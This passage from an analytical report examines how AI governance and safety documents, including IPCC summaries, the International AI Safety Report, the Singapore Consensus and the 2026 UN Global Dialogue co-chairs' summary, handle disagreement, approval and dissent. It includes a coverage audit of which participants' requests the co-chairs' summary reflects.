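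Budescu thinks the definitions are partly to blame, because the IPCC's "very likely" is narrower and more extreme than what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. His team based new cut-offs on how Americans use the words, then applied them to the British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He recommends ranges that don't overlap, such as 60% to 85% for "likely", and always printing the numbers beside the word.

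These experiments tested probability words on the general public, so they do not show how diplomats read "many participants". But there is little reason to think vague quantifiers work better than probability words, and adding the count is easy. "Many speakers (14 of 40)" is only slightly longer than "many speakers", and readers do not have to look up a definition on another page.

### One dispute in five drafts

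The argument about open-weight models depends largely on their marginal, or counterfactual, risk, meaning the risk they pose compared with closed models. Nobody has established how large that risk is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "clear benefits" of open models, including innovation and safety research, but adds that it is "unclear how much counterfactual risk" they will pose.

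In a hypothetical meeting, 40 people discuss whether developers should release the weights of their most capable models. Twenty-four support release after safety tests, 12 oppose release, and 4 support it without conditions. Nine of the 12 opponents work for companies that sell access to closed models. All 40 accept that open models help outside researchers and that nobody can recall a model after its release, but they disagree about how much risk a release adds.

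| Draft | Reading it invites |
|---|---|
| **Named by employer:** "Most opponents of release work for companies that sell closed models." | The opponents are protecting their profits, so their arguments don't matter. |
| **Quantifier:** "Most speakers supported release after safety tests." | The question is nearly settled. |
| **Both sides:** "Some speakers said open models help researchers. Others said developers cannot recall them." | The room was evenly split, and each side rejected the other's point. |
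| **General claim:** "Speakers agreed that open models bring both benefits and risks." | There was no serious dispute. |
| **Narrow scope:** "Speakers discussed how to make safeguards in open models harder to remove." | Developers will release the models anyway, and only the engineering remains. |

All five sentences could be accurate. The first gives readers information they need, since the opponents' employers would gain if open competitors disappeared. But it leaves out three opponents who have no such interest, and it gives readers a motive instead of an argument. If the drafter names the opponents' employers, they should also name the supporters' employers, some of which may be companies that build products on free models.

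In the second draft, "most" means 60% of the speakers, but a reader could just as easily take it to mean 90%. The third draft misidentifies what the speakers disagree about, even though it looks like the fairest of the five. All 40 people accept both of the reasons it gives. A minister who read it might order a study of whether open models help researchers, which would not settle the disagreement.

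A better version combines the counts with the point of dispute: "Of 40 speakers, 24 supported release after safety tests, 12 opposed release and 4 supported it without conditions. They disagreed mainly about how much open models add to the risk from closed ones." A second paragraph could give each side's estimate of the added risk, its evidence and its speakers' employers.

The drafter can find the point of dispute by asking each side what evidence would change its mind. If both give the same answer, that is probably where they disagree. If one side says that no evidence would, the dispute is about values, and the drafter should say so in the summary.

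### When to include a fringe view

The four people who want no conditions are a small minority, and the drafter has to decide whether to include them in the summary. The drafter could create false balance by making a rare or poorly supported view look like an equal rival to the main one, or false consensus by making a group look united when some of its members disagree.

Whether a view counts as fringe depends on which people the drafter counts. Safety researchers and people in industry differed so much in Field's survey that a warning about catastrophe could be routine at a safety conference but fringe at a trade fair. A drafter who calls a view "marginal" should name the group in which few people hold it.

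Opponents of including fringe views worry most about people who profit from doubt. If 97 of 100 scientists accept a finding and the summary gives each side a paragraph, the other three get half the space. Budescu and colleagues noted that some critics of the IPCC used scientific uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings. A company that wants to avoid regulation could use the phrase "experts disagree" in the same way, and a few dissenting experts would be enough to make the phrase true.

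The IPCC's guidance offers some protection against this. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. For example, nobody can recall a model after its release, and summary writers don't need to find someone who disputes this.

The best reason to include rare views is that agreement within a group can be misleading. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident, and that they stay too close to figures from earlier drafts. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion. This takes a few minutes and records the original range of estimates, so a drafter can see whether someone changed their mind because of an argument or just stopped objecting.

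Rare views also matter when the harm they warn about is very large. A 1% chance that a million people die amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, while a 50% chance that 1,000 people die amounts to 500. The guidance therefore encourages authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. Such a view also needs some evidence behind it, since otherwise a person could make almost any claim seem important by imagining a bigger disaster.

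A drafter screening minority positions could reasonably start with the 2025 Safety Report's tests for good sources. Bengio looked for work that describes its methods, discusses objections in good faith and makes its limitations clear, and a paper with an unpopular conclusion can do all three. The drafter should ignore the test of whether the work had been influential among scientists, because it favours views that are already popular.

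Governments' positions need a different standard, because governments can act on them whether or not the evidence supports them. If a powerful country is alone in objecting to binding rules, a chair's summary should report the objection even if the arguments for it are poor. It should attribute the objection to that country and not present it as a finding about whether binding rules work.

A summary can include a minority view without giving it equal space. One sentence can state the view, the reason for it and how many people held it: "Four of the 40 speakers wanted no conditions on release, because they thought tests would favour large companies."

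This works less well for disputes about values. Evidence can show how much risk a model adds, but not whether people should accept that risk in return for cheaper medicine or faster research. A drafter can report that an answer to such a question was unpopular, but has no grounds for calling it wrong.

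## Review, approval and recorded dissent

After a drafter has described the disagreements, someone has to decide whether to accept the wording. Organisers of AI safety texts have mostly left this to a chair or a group of writers. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses a much stricter procedure called line-by-line approval, in which government delegates must agree on every sentence of a summary. The approval procedure determines who can remove a claim and whether readers learn that someone objected to it.

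| Procedure | Who comments | Who has the last word | Can one government stop a sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair alone: Bletchley Chair's Summary | Anyone the chair chooses to ask | The chair | No |
| Rounds of comments: Singapore Consensus | Everyone at the conference | The writers, with a committee | No |
| Experts with government advisers: International AI Safety Report | Government nominees, companies, civil society and outside scientists | The writers and the chair | No |
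| Government approval: IPCC summaries | Scientists and governments | Governments, with the authors checking accuracy | Usually |
| Expert panel: UN Scientific Panel on AI | Members and any experts they consult | The 40 members | No |

### When the chair decides alone

A chair's summary takes the fewest steps. The secretariat drafts it from its notes, and the chair edits it, perhaps after showing some passages to a few delegations, and then publishes it. The UK issued its Chair's Summary on the last day of the Bletchley summit, so the roughly 150 participants had almost no time to comment on it.

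When delegations don't have to approve a chair's summary, the chair can produce it quickly and describe their differences more frankly, because no delegation can strike out an embarrassing account of its own position. At the opening of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, co-chair Rein Tammsaar said the aim was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", according to the UN transcript.

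A participant whose view the chair misreports can do little except complain in public, unless the chair lets speakers check how the draft reports their remarks.

### Singapore's rounds of comments

The Singapore organisers gave participants a complete draft to react to. According to Tegmark and colleagues, a planning committee of eight prepared the 2025 draft from the International AI Safety Report and 13 other sets of research priorities, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants commented in writing and at the meeting on 26 April, and the writers revised the text over several rounds. The 2026 edition started from the 2025 text and went through similar steps. It had a steering committee of 14 and more than 100 participants from 13 countries, who met on 18 and 19 May.

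The writers can draw on many people's knowledge this way without giving anyone a veto. But they mention no vote in their account of the process, and no threshold for the "broad consensus" they wanted to capture. They use "consensus" in its scientific sense, and had to judge how general the agreement was. Priorities in the first draft also have an advantage, because they survive unless people object, while a missing priority needs somebody to propose it and others to support it.

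The 2026 writers said they were encouraged by the high level of expert agreement on research priorities. The participants may well have agreed, but the document is weak evidence of this because the writers designed it to collect points of agreement. If participants had disputed half the proposals and the writers had dropped them, the rest would still have looked like a consensus.

Review by a large group doesn't catch every mistake either. Tegmark and colleagues divide research into risk assessment (area 1), development (area 2) and control (area 3), and show how the areas overlap using an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. By their definitions, the filter is part of control if "the system" means only the language model, and part of development if the system includes the filter. After several rounds of comments, the published caption still contains a harmless error. It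 gives these areas as 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 2, perhaps because someone renumbered them.

The Singapore writers are open about many of the limitations of their work. Besides leaving out policy research, they acknowledge that:

- researchers use incompatible definitions and classifications, which made their proposals hard to combine;
- the text covers general-purpose AI, and so leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars;
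- contributors spoke for themselves, so an OpenAI employee's name on the list does not commit OpenAI;
- the text points out only some of the areas in which competitors would benefit from sharing research.

In 2026 the writers added a more fundamental limitation, which is that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them, since existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The new edition has a companion report on AI agents, which draws partly on what leading developers told the organisers about their own practices. Its writers caution that the evidence behind its ten principles varies considerably.

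### Advice without a veto

Governments formally review the *International AI Safety Report* but have no power over its text. For the 2026 edition, more than 30 people wrote the chapters, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. The writers and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, used the comments they thought appropriate. The government nominees gave "technical feedback only", and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report.

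The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out how disputes are handled for both the report's interim edition of May 2024 and its full edition of January 2025. The chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus among the nominees by settling their objections. If that fails, the chair decides. The nominees then receive a near-final version and can ask for a differing view to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

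On its page about the 2025 edition, the UK government claims there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This goes too far, since the same page mentions valuable input from industry. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), also thanked the nominees for helping to shape its scope. Comments can influence writers even when they are free to reject them. It would be more accurate to say that no company or government controlled the content.

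Companies' role has grown since the interim edition, when Bengio excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest (although Japan's nominee worked for Sony). He then invited companies to submit evidence, because they drive much of the progress in AI and publish research on its risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them for 2026. The acknowledgements list the reviewers but not the changes they asked for, so readers cannot tell whether a company got a finding softened or only corrected a factual error.

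The UK government also has a less visible role through the secretariat. Nine of the 14 members of the 2026 secretariat work for the UK's AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Bengio's institute, Mila. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collates the nominees' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. This work is mostly administrative, but the way the secretariat condenses 32 people's comments affects which ones the writers notice.

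### How governments approve an IPCC summary

When the UK government announced the principles for Bengio's report, it said that best practice at the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired them. It did not adopt the IPCC's best-known step. An IPCC report goes through the following stages:

1. Governments agree an outline, and the IPCC selects scientists to write the chapters.
2. Other scientists review a first draft. Scientists and governments then review a second draft, along with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials read.
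3. The authors answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. The 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000.
4. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.
5. Delegates and authors meet, usually for about a week, and go through the summary on a screen sentence by sentence. Small groups work on the difficult passages. The authors check that each change is consistent with the chapters.
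6. The chair declares a sentence approved when nobody objects any longer.

Governments approve only the summary line by line. They "accept" the long chapters as a whole. The meeting decides by consensus in the diplomatic sense, so any of the IPCC's 195 member governments can hold up a sentence by objecting to it. If the delegates cannot agree, the rules let a government ask for its differing view to be recorded. In practice, the meeting usually continues, sometimes through the night, until the delegates find wording that everyone can agree to or drop the passage.

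### What approval removes and adds

Governments made the best-known cuts in Berlin in April 2014, while approving the summary of an IPCC report on reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the text in his section of the summary, including nearly all the explanations and examples. They removed anything that made any government uncomfortable. Governments also took out figures that grouped countries by income, which would have shown how fast emissions were growing in middle-income countries. Stavins suggested that policymakers had in effect written a summary that was meant to inform them.

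The material cut from the summary remained public in the full report, but few ministers read a chapter of a thousand-page document. The cuts concerned questions that governments were negotiating at the time. Some of the delegates in Berlin were also climate negotiators, with a direct interest in how the summary described their countries.

One section of one summary does not show what governments usually do. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive drafts of several IPCC summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer. Many of the changes clarified a point or added context. Some of the researchers had helped run the IPCC process, so they knew it in detail and perhaps had a reason to think well of it.

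Stavins's experience is compatible with this finding. Suppose a draft has 100 sentences, and governments delete the ten bluntest and add 30 that explain or qualify the others. The summary is now a fifth longer, but a minister who wanted to know which countries' emissions were rising fastest would learn less from it. Somebody would have to compare the drafts claim by claim to measure that loss.

Scientists, as well as governments, can tone down a text. *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, argues that scientists' own search for agreement can hide extreme possibilities. Its main example is sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range left out the possibility of ice sheets flowing faster into the sea, because models could not yet represent it. The summary explained the omission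 and stated that no upper limit could be given, but a coastal planner could easily have remembered 59 centimetres as the worst case. The IPCC's next report, which made some allowance for faster ice flow, projected up to 98 centimetres by 2100 for the highest emissions, though the dates and scenarios differ slightly.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted to keep consensus, which they thought had been essential for establishing that the climate was warming. They also wanted assessments to describe the range of views among the authors, including their disagreements.

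Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, reviewed comparisons of earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several important effects of warming and had overestimated less often. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and detachment, so a dramatic conclusion can feel unscientific to them even when the evidence supports it. The researchers chose their cases instead of sampling them at random. Oppenheimer also co-wrote this paper, so it is not fully independent support for his earlier argument. Scientists have also erred in the other direction, as when a 2007 IPCC chapter wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

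If Brysse and colleagues are right, leaving governments out of AI assessments will not prevent understatement, because much of it happens before governments see a draft. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report shows at least one sign of this. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI reported results from a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio acknowledged that he and many other experts had thought this out of reach until recently. But a single surprise does not establish a pattern, and this one concerned AI capabilities, which people can test. Nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against a record of past ones, as climate scientists can check sea-level forecasts against measurements.

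Bengio added a chair's note saying that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. Under line-by-line approval, governments would have had to agree to the note, and the report might have come out late or without it.

### Does approval make governments own the result?

Defenders of line-by-line approval accept that it is slow but argue that it is worth the time. Mach and colleagues say it builds joint ownership of the findings. A government that has spent a week agreeing on each sentence will find it hard to claim later that scientists invented the findings. Its officials can also question the authors during that week, and may understand the findings better than if they had only read a finished report.

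This ownership can be limited. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States stated that its approval did not imply endorsement of the findings. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the US, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. They had agreed to the summary's wording but objected to a verb that might suggest they should act on it. However, they did not get the summary rewritten, and other governments could still quote it to them.

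In May 2025, while governments were negotiating the design of the UN's scientific panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a council of governments approve the panel's reports "to encourage political buy-in". The council would aim for consensus, but a two-thirds majority could amend a passage or approve the whole report, and notes would record dissenting opinions.

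On a council of 30, for example, 20 votes would be enough. The US and China could not block a sentence even if they voted together, whereas at the IPCC either could hold it up alone. But 20 governments could also vote out a finding that nearly every scientist supported, so the proposal protects the text better from a single objector than from a large bloc. Outvoted governments would also feel little ownership of the text, and they might be the ones with the most advanced AI companies.

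The alternative is to make a report acceptable by leaving out recommendations. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies of this kind stay independent, avoid prescribing policy and make their findings directly useful for decisions. At a press briefing on 1 July 2026, Bengio argued that recommendations would politicise the UN panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the panel with him, said leaving them out makes its report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila, according to the United Nations transcript. It is too early to know whether governments will treat a report they did not approve as their own.

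### The UN panel's "minimum"

The General Assembly did not give itself the power to approve the reports of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations states in its FAQ that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments had their influence earlier, through the selection of the panel's members. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

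The panel also had to decide how its members would settle disagreements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the founding document did not say how the panel's procedures should be defined, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. The members elected their co-chairs on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, which Ressa said they had written in about a month and a half.

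The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) sets out its only visible rule for disagreement in a disclaimer. The panel claims full discretion over the content and describes it as "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom is expected to endorse every point. It adds that members' agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

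*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an earlier United Nations advisory body, has a similar disclaimer. It calls the text a "majority consensus", which fits neither the diplomatic nor the scientific meaning of "consensus". The panel changed "majority" to "broad" but kept most of the other wording, so its disclaimer is probably better evidence of UN drafting habits than of how these 40 people settled their differences.

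At the briefing, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". She said that getting 40 scientists to agree moves a text towards the centre, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She wanted governments to read it as the least they should worry about. But the report's disclaimer excuses members from endorsing every point, which suggests that they did not all agree on everything in it.

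Simple arithmetic suggests why the disclaimer is closer to the truth. Suppose each of the 40 members has a 98% chance of accepting any given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 accept it is 0.98^40, or about 45%. A strict unanimity rule would then remove more than half of the sentences, even though each member accepts almost all of them. With 195 governments, the chance falls to about 2%. In practice, people persuade each other and let small points go, so much more of the text survives. But the more people who have to agree, the more a text depends on their willingness to stay quiet about things they doubt.

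*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) criticised the panel for smoothing over its disagreements when its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. The paper asked the panel to publish a threshold for consensus, a procedure for minority views, and records of its deliberations. These requests are reasonable, although the paper misquotes the panel's disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member is *expected* to, so some members may. Dignum served on the advisory body that used almost the same disclaimer in 2024.

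Tucker and colleagues think the panel gave too much prominence to catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of existing systems. Ressa thinks the report understates the danger. Both could be right, since a panel can devote many pages to catastrophe because its best-known members study it, and still describe the danger in terms mild enough for its most sceptical member to accept. Without a record of what the members proposed and rejected, outsiders cannot check either claim.

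The short timetable excuses some of this. The panel called the report preliminary and promised to update it during the year. But recording a dissent takes less time than negotiating it away, so a hurried group has more reason to publish disagreements.

### Ways to put dissent on the record

| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minority statement | Dissenters explain their view in their own words, usually in an appendix | People who read only the summary never see it |
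| Footnote | A note beside the disputed sentence gives the objection | There is little room for reasons |
| Reservation | A government joins the text but records that it does not accept a passage | It may state a position without explaining it |
| Withdrawn name | A contributor leaves the list of authors or supporters | Readers may not notice, or know why |

Only the 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report has a section for signed dissent. The section, headed "Differing views", contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and could give policymakers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the second, he asked for more on AI's effects on education, information and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

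The edition records no dissent from the other 31 nominees on the panel. They may have been satisfied, perhaps because the chair had already met their objections. They may also have been reluctant to embarrass him in public, or too busy to write anything. A short list of dissents is therefore weak evidence of agreement, especially since the contributors admitted elsewhere in the same edition that they still disagreed with one another.

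Seoighe's notes are still useful because readers can compare them with later editions. The 2025 edition added a passage near the front stating that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective most of the time. This may have been a response to his first note, though other reviewers could have asked for the same thing. His second request was less successful in the long run, since the 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy from its scope. He was on the panel again in 2025, but neither that edition's contents page nor the 2026 one lists a section for differing views. Recording dissent seems to have remained an option, as the UK government's notice about Bengio's panel, last updated in July 2025, still stated that the report could note dissenting views.

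The contents pages of the two Singapore editions and the UN panel's preliminary report list no such section either. The Bletchley Chair's Summary has a "range of views" but no signed objections. The UN panel's disclaimer means its members do not have to defend every line, but it gives no information about any dispute. The disclaimer would be the same whether each of the 40 members objected to a different minor detail or 19 of them rejected the central finding on loss of control.

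Dissent is hardest to interpret when someone withdraws their name. When the economist Richard Tol left the team writing an IPCC summary before its approval in 2014, people knew why because he told reporters that the draft was alarmist. The US had a nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel in 2024 and 2025, but it is not among the 29 countries and three international organisations listed in 2026. The list doesn't show whether the US objected to the content, disliked the process or failed to nominate anyone. A refusal to sign a declaration is at least public. The US and the UK declined to sign the one from the 2025 Paris summit, and the UK explained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance.

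Organisers could get more informative dissents by asking for them in a set form. They could number the sentences in the near-final text and give each member a week to mark every sentence as "accept", "accept with doubts" or "object". Anyone who objected would have to propose other wording and give a reason in at most 50 words. The report could then print "three of 40 members objected" beside a disputed sentence, with the reasons in an appendix. Seoighe's complaint about the general tone would have been more useful in this form, because he would have had to point to the sentences he found too bleak.

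Some members would use dissent notes to lobby for an employer or a government, and others would stay silent for fear of annoying one. Organisers can discourage lobbying by printing objectors' names, but printing only the number of objections makes it easier to object. If panel members depend on governments or AI companies for their jobs, it makes sense to publish the number of objections to each sentence and let each objector decide whether to sign.

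## Checking a summary against its inputs: the 2026 UN Global Dialogue

The co-chairs of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance did not need anyone's approval for their summary, so readers who want to know how well it reflects the discussion have to compare it with what people said and wrote. Enough of the speeches, submissions and transcripts are public for an outsider to do this.

### What the co-chairs published

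At the closing plenary on 7 July 2026, co-chair Rein Tammsaar promised that the summary would "reflect faithfully both the convergence and the diversity of views expressed", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. He and Egriselda López released the 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation says they used it to describe how the process unfolded and where it should go next. They also noted calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

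In the Co-Chairs' Summary, López and Tammsaar list four "areas of emerging convergence":

1. AI holds significant promise for development, innovation and people's lives, but also has wide-ranging social, economic, ethical and cultural implications. The promise depends on weighing opportunities against risks and on building capacity, "not access alone".
2. Persistent gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them takes investment, cooperation, capacity-building and access to technology.
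3. Human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harms, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Inclusive and interoperable approaches require more international cooperation and the involvement of all stakeholders, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on them.

The audit below covers only these four paragraphs of the 18 pages. "Omitted" means missing from the convergences, though the co-chairs may have reported the same point elsewhere. The audit also tests only half of Tammsaar's promise, because a list of convergences isn't expected to show the diversity of views. Readers can test the other half by searching the full text for the disputes mentioned below, such as whether rules on AI should be binding.

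### How to do the audit

1. **List the points.** Choose a set of inputs and write down each distinct request or claim. Do this before studying the summary, because it is tempting to pick the points that prove a suspicion.
2. **Mark each point.** It is *included* if the summary has the same claim with about the same force. It is *softened* if a reader could still recognise the subject but the claim has become weaker or more general. It is *omitted* if a reader could not recognise it, and *contradicted* if the summary has the opposite claim.
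3. **Compute coverage for each group.** Strict coverage is the number of included points divided by all the group's points. Broad coverage also counts the softened ones.
4. **Work backwards.** Take each claim in the summary and look for the people who supported it, and for anyone who objected.

The first three steps show what is missing from the summary, and the fourth can show claims that had little support, which an auditor starting from the inputs would miss.

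### Six requests from civil society

The five civil society coalitions that asked for changes to the Dialogue's format also made six requests about the substance of AI governance specifically for the summary. The copy of their report on the Global Network Initiative website is dated 31 July, while Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, dates it 27 July. Either way, the co-chairs had more than five weeks to read it.

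| Request | Closest wording in the convergences | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing and deploying AI | Opportunities "weighed against" risks | Omitted |
| Call for bans or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights, with named examples | None | Omitted |
| Acknowledge that international law, including human rights law, already applies to AI | Human rights "must be considered" | Softened |
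| Encourage states and companies to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments | Considering rights "throughout the AI life cycle" | Omitted |
| Call for global cooperation on liability for AI harms | International cooperation in general | Omitted |
| Address unequal impacts by gender, age, disability and other characteristics | Protection of children; gaps between countries | Softened |

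The co-chairs' summary fully includes none of the six, softens two and omits four, so strict coverage is 0% and broad coverage is 33%. It contradicts none of them. It would have contradicted the second if the co-chairs had written that no use of AI needs a ban.

The softer legal request gives companies more discretion. If human rights law already applies, a company that violates it is acting illegally now. But a company that only has to consider human rights can think about children's privacy, decide that a new feature justifies the loss of privacy, and claim to have done what the co-chairs asked.

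A precautionary approach means acting on a plausible threat of serious harm before the evidence is complete. Someone who weighs opportunities against risks might act that early or might wait for proof. Tammsaar came closer to the coalitions' position in his closing speech, when he said the UN's scientific panel had asked governments "not to wait for certainty before acting".

The coalitions gave six examples of what to ban: biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, targeting decisions without meaningful human control, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats meaningfully worse. If an auditor counted each example as a separate request, there would be 11 requests instead of six, and broad coverage would fall to 2 of 11 (18%). If an auditor read "throughout the AI life cycle" as including due diligence,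 that request would count as softened, and broad coverage would rise to 3 of 6 (50%). The coalitions also wanted a summary from the "thematic co-chairs" to reaffirm the mandate of the UN human rights office. Adding that as a seventh request would make broad coverage 2 of 7 (29%). Strict coverage is zero in all these versions, so it depends less on the auditor's choices. With so few requests, the counts are more informative than the percentages.

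The coalitions wrote that they drew on discussions at the Dialogue and on gaps they had identified. A chair has no duty to report a point that nobody raised, so an auditor should check whether speakers made these arguments in Geneva. The United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, the transcript of the human rights session, shows that they did. High Commissioner Volker Türk called human rights law "a binding legal framework" and described due diligence as essential. A panellist from the National Law University in Delhi asked who is liable when laws are national and companies are global. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, described AI's unequal effects on women and girls. The digital rights group Access Now called for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of international law, according to its *Oral Statement* (2026) from the same session.

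### What happened to governments' points

Low coverage for civil society would suggest bias only if other groups did better. The next table applies the same marks to three government texts. The first is the April version of the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which lists nine subjects the bloc thought were missing from the draft agenda or too thinly covered. The other two are speeches from the Dialogue in July: the G77's, and the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

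| Text | Included | Softened | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| G77 and China, April | Link to sustainable development | Financing; fair participation of developing countries; central role for the UN | Environment; jobs; sanctions; practical uses in farming, health and education; accountability of companies |
| G77 and China, July | Capacity-building as a lasting priority; capacity to shape AI as well as access to it | Financing; linking the Dialogue to practical projects; coherence across the UN; the UN as the most legitimate forum | Transparency, accountability, oversight and safeguards against bias; governments at the centre of the process |
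| EU, July | International cooperation; stakeholder participation | Human rights law as a foundation; decisive action to protect children; safeguards alongside benefits | Independent scientific evidence as a basis for policy; timely information-sharing on frontier AI |

Coverage for all four texts is as follows:

| Text | Points | Strict coverage | Broad coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five coalitions, July | 6 | 0 (0%) | 2 (33%) |
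| G77 and China, April | 9 | 1 (11%) | 4 (44%) |
| G77 and China, July | 8 | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) |
| EU, July | 7 | 2 (29%) | 5 (71%) |

The summary covered the points in governments' July speeches at about twice the rate of civil society's requests. But the speeches contain many general aims, such as more cooperation, which fit easily into a short list of convergences, while the coalitions made narrow legal demands. The G77's April list is a fairer comparison because, like the coalitions' demands, it consists of subjects that a group feared the organisers would neglect. Its broad coverage was 44%, compared with 33% for the coalitions, a difference of less than one request on a list of six.

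The four convergences also omit some of the governments' more contentious points. They do not mention binding rules, although Austria's representative told the closing plenary that the world needs a binding framework because "voluntary guidelines are not enough", and the G77 had on 8 May called voluntary approaches alone "insufficient to address systemic risks". The co-chairs had a good reason not to claim convergence here, given American opposition to global governance of AI, but a dispute of this size should then appear among the diverse views that Tammsaar promised to report.

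### Working back from the claims

The first convergence, on capacity as well as access, has broad support. A speaker reporting to the plenary from the session on opportunities said that "access is not the finish line". The G77 predicted in July that the next divide would be over the capacity to shape technology. Companies agreed, and AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) includes the sentence "access to technology alone is not enough", which is close to the co-chairs' wording. The resemblance does not prove corporate influence, because more than 130 developing countries were making the same argument; a position that only companies held would be better evidence.

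The second convergence, on gaps between countries, also has strong support, though some of it is easy to count twice. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue", and the G77 used almost the same words. The South Centre is a think tank of developing countries, many of which belong to the G77, so the two statements are not independent. Czechia's call to make capacity-building part of the global AI agenda adds more support because it came from outside that bloc.

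The reports from the sessions need checking too. Jovan Kurbalija of the Diplo Foundation told the plenary that 43 speakers had used 12,084 words in the session on AI divides. According to the transcript, they mentioned "knowledge" 35 times and "data" 63 times, and he concluded that knowledge was possibly more important. Those counts don't support his conclusion, unless he or the software swapped them. Even correct word counts would show only what people talked about, not what they wanted done.

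The co-chairs described these gaps without mentioning who holds the resources that others lack. The G77 had complained that a small number of countries and corporations control data, computing power and infrastructure, and the South Centre objected to "a handful of large economies" deciding how to govern AI. Without these complaints, the second convergence appears to describe a shortage that money could fix, but the countries concerned were also describing an imbalance of power.

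In his closing speech in July, Tammsaar said that "no single country, company, or institution can govern this technology alone". Two months later, he used the same sentence, with "government" in place of "country", as the main sentence of the fourth convergence. Several other speakers had made the same point, so the claim is fair. But he had settled on it before he could have read the statements that participants were still sending in, which suggests that those statements had little effect on this part of the summary.

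The same convergence includes "multistakeholder engagement". An auditor would record that almost everyone at the Dialogue supported this but that they disagreed about who should make decisions. The G77 said on 8 May that it wanted to preserve "the intergovernmental nature of this process" and keep member states at the core of decision-making. The civil society coalitions wanted a bigger role for themselves and for the communities that AI affects.

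Quotations of a summary can also differ from its text. The Center on International Cooperation quotes the co-chairs as calling the UN a "distinctive platform", but the text on the UN Innovation Network website has "distinctive convening platform". The word "convening" limits the claim to hosting meetings, which governments that oppose UN regulation can probably accept more easily.

Sources also differ on attendance. Ayalew and colleagues reported 4,200 participants, but Tammsaar called them "registered participants" in the closing speech, and CADE gives more than 3,000. If CADE's figure counts the people who turned up, about 71% of those registered did so. Either figure may include people who followed online, so neither is a reliable basis for calculating what share of participants held a view.

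### Did governments converge on human rights?

In an October article on EJIL: Talk!, Ayalew and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the third convergence. They concluded that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions", because the G77 and China and several other governments left human rights out of their July statements.

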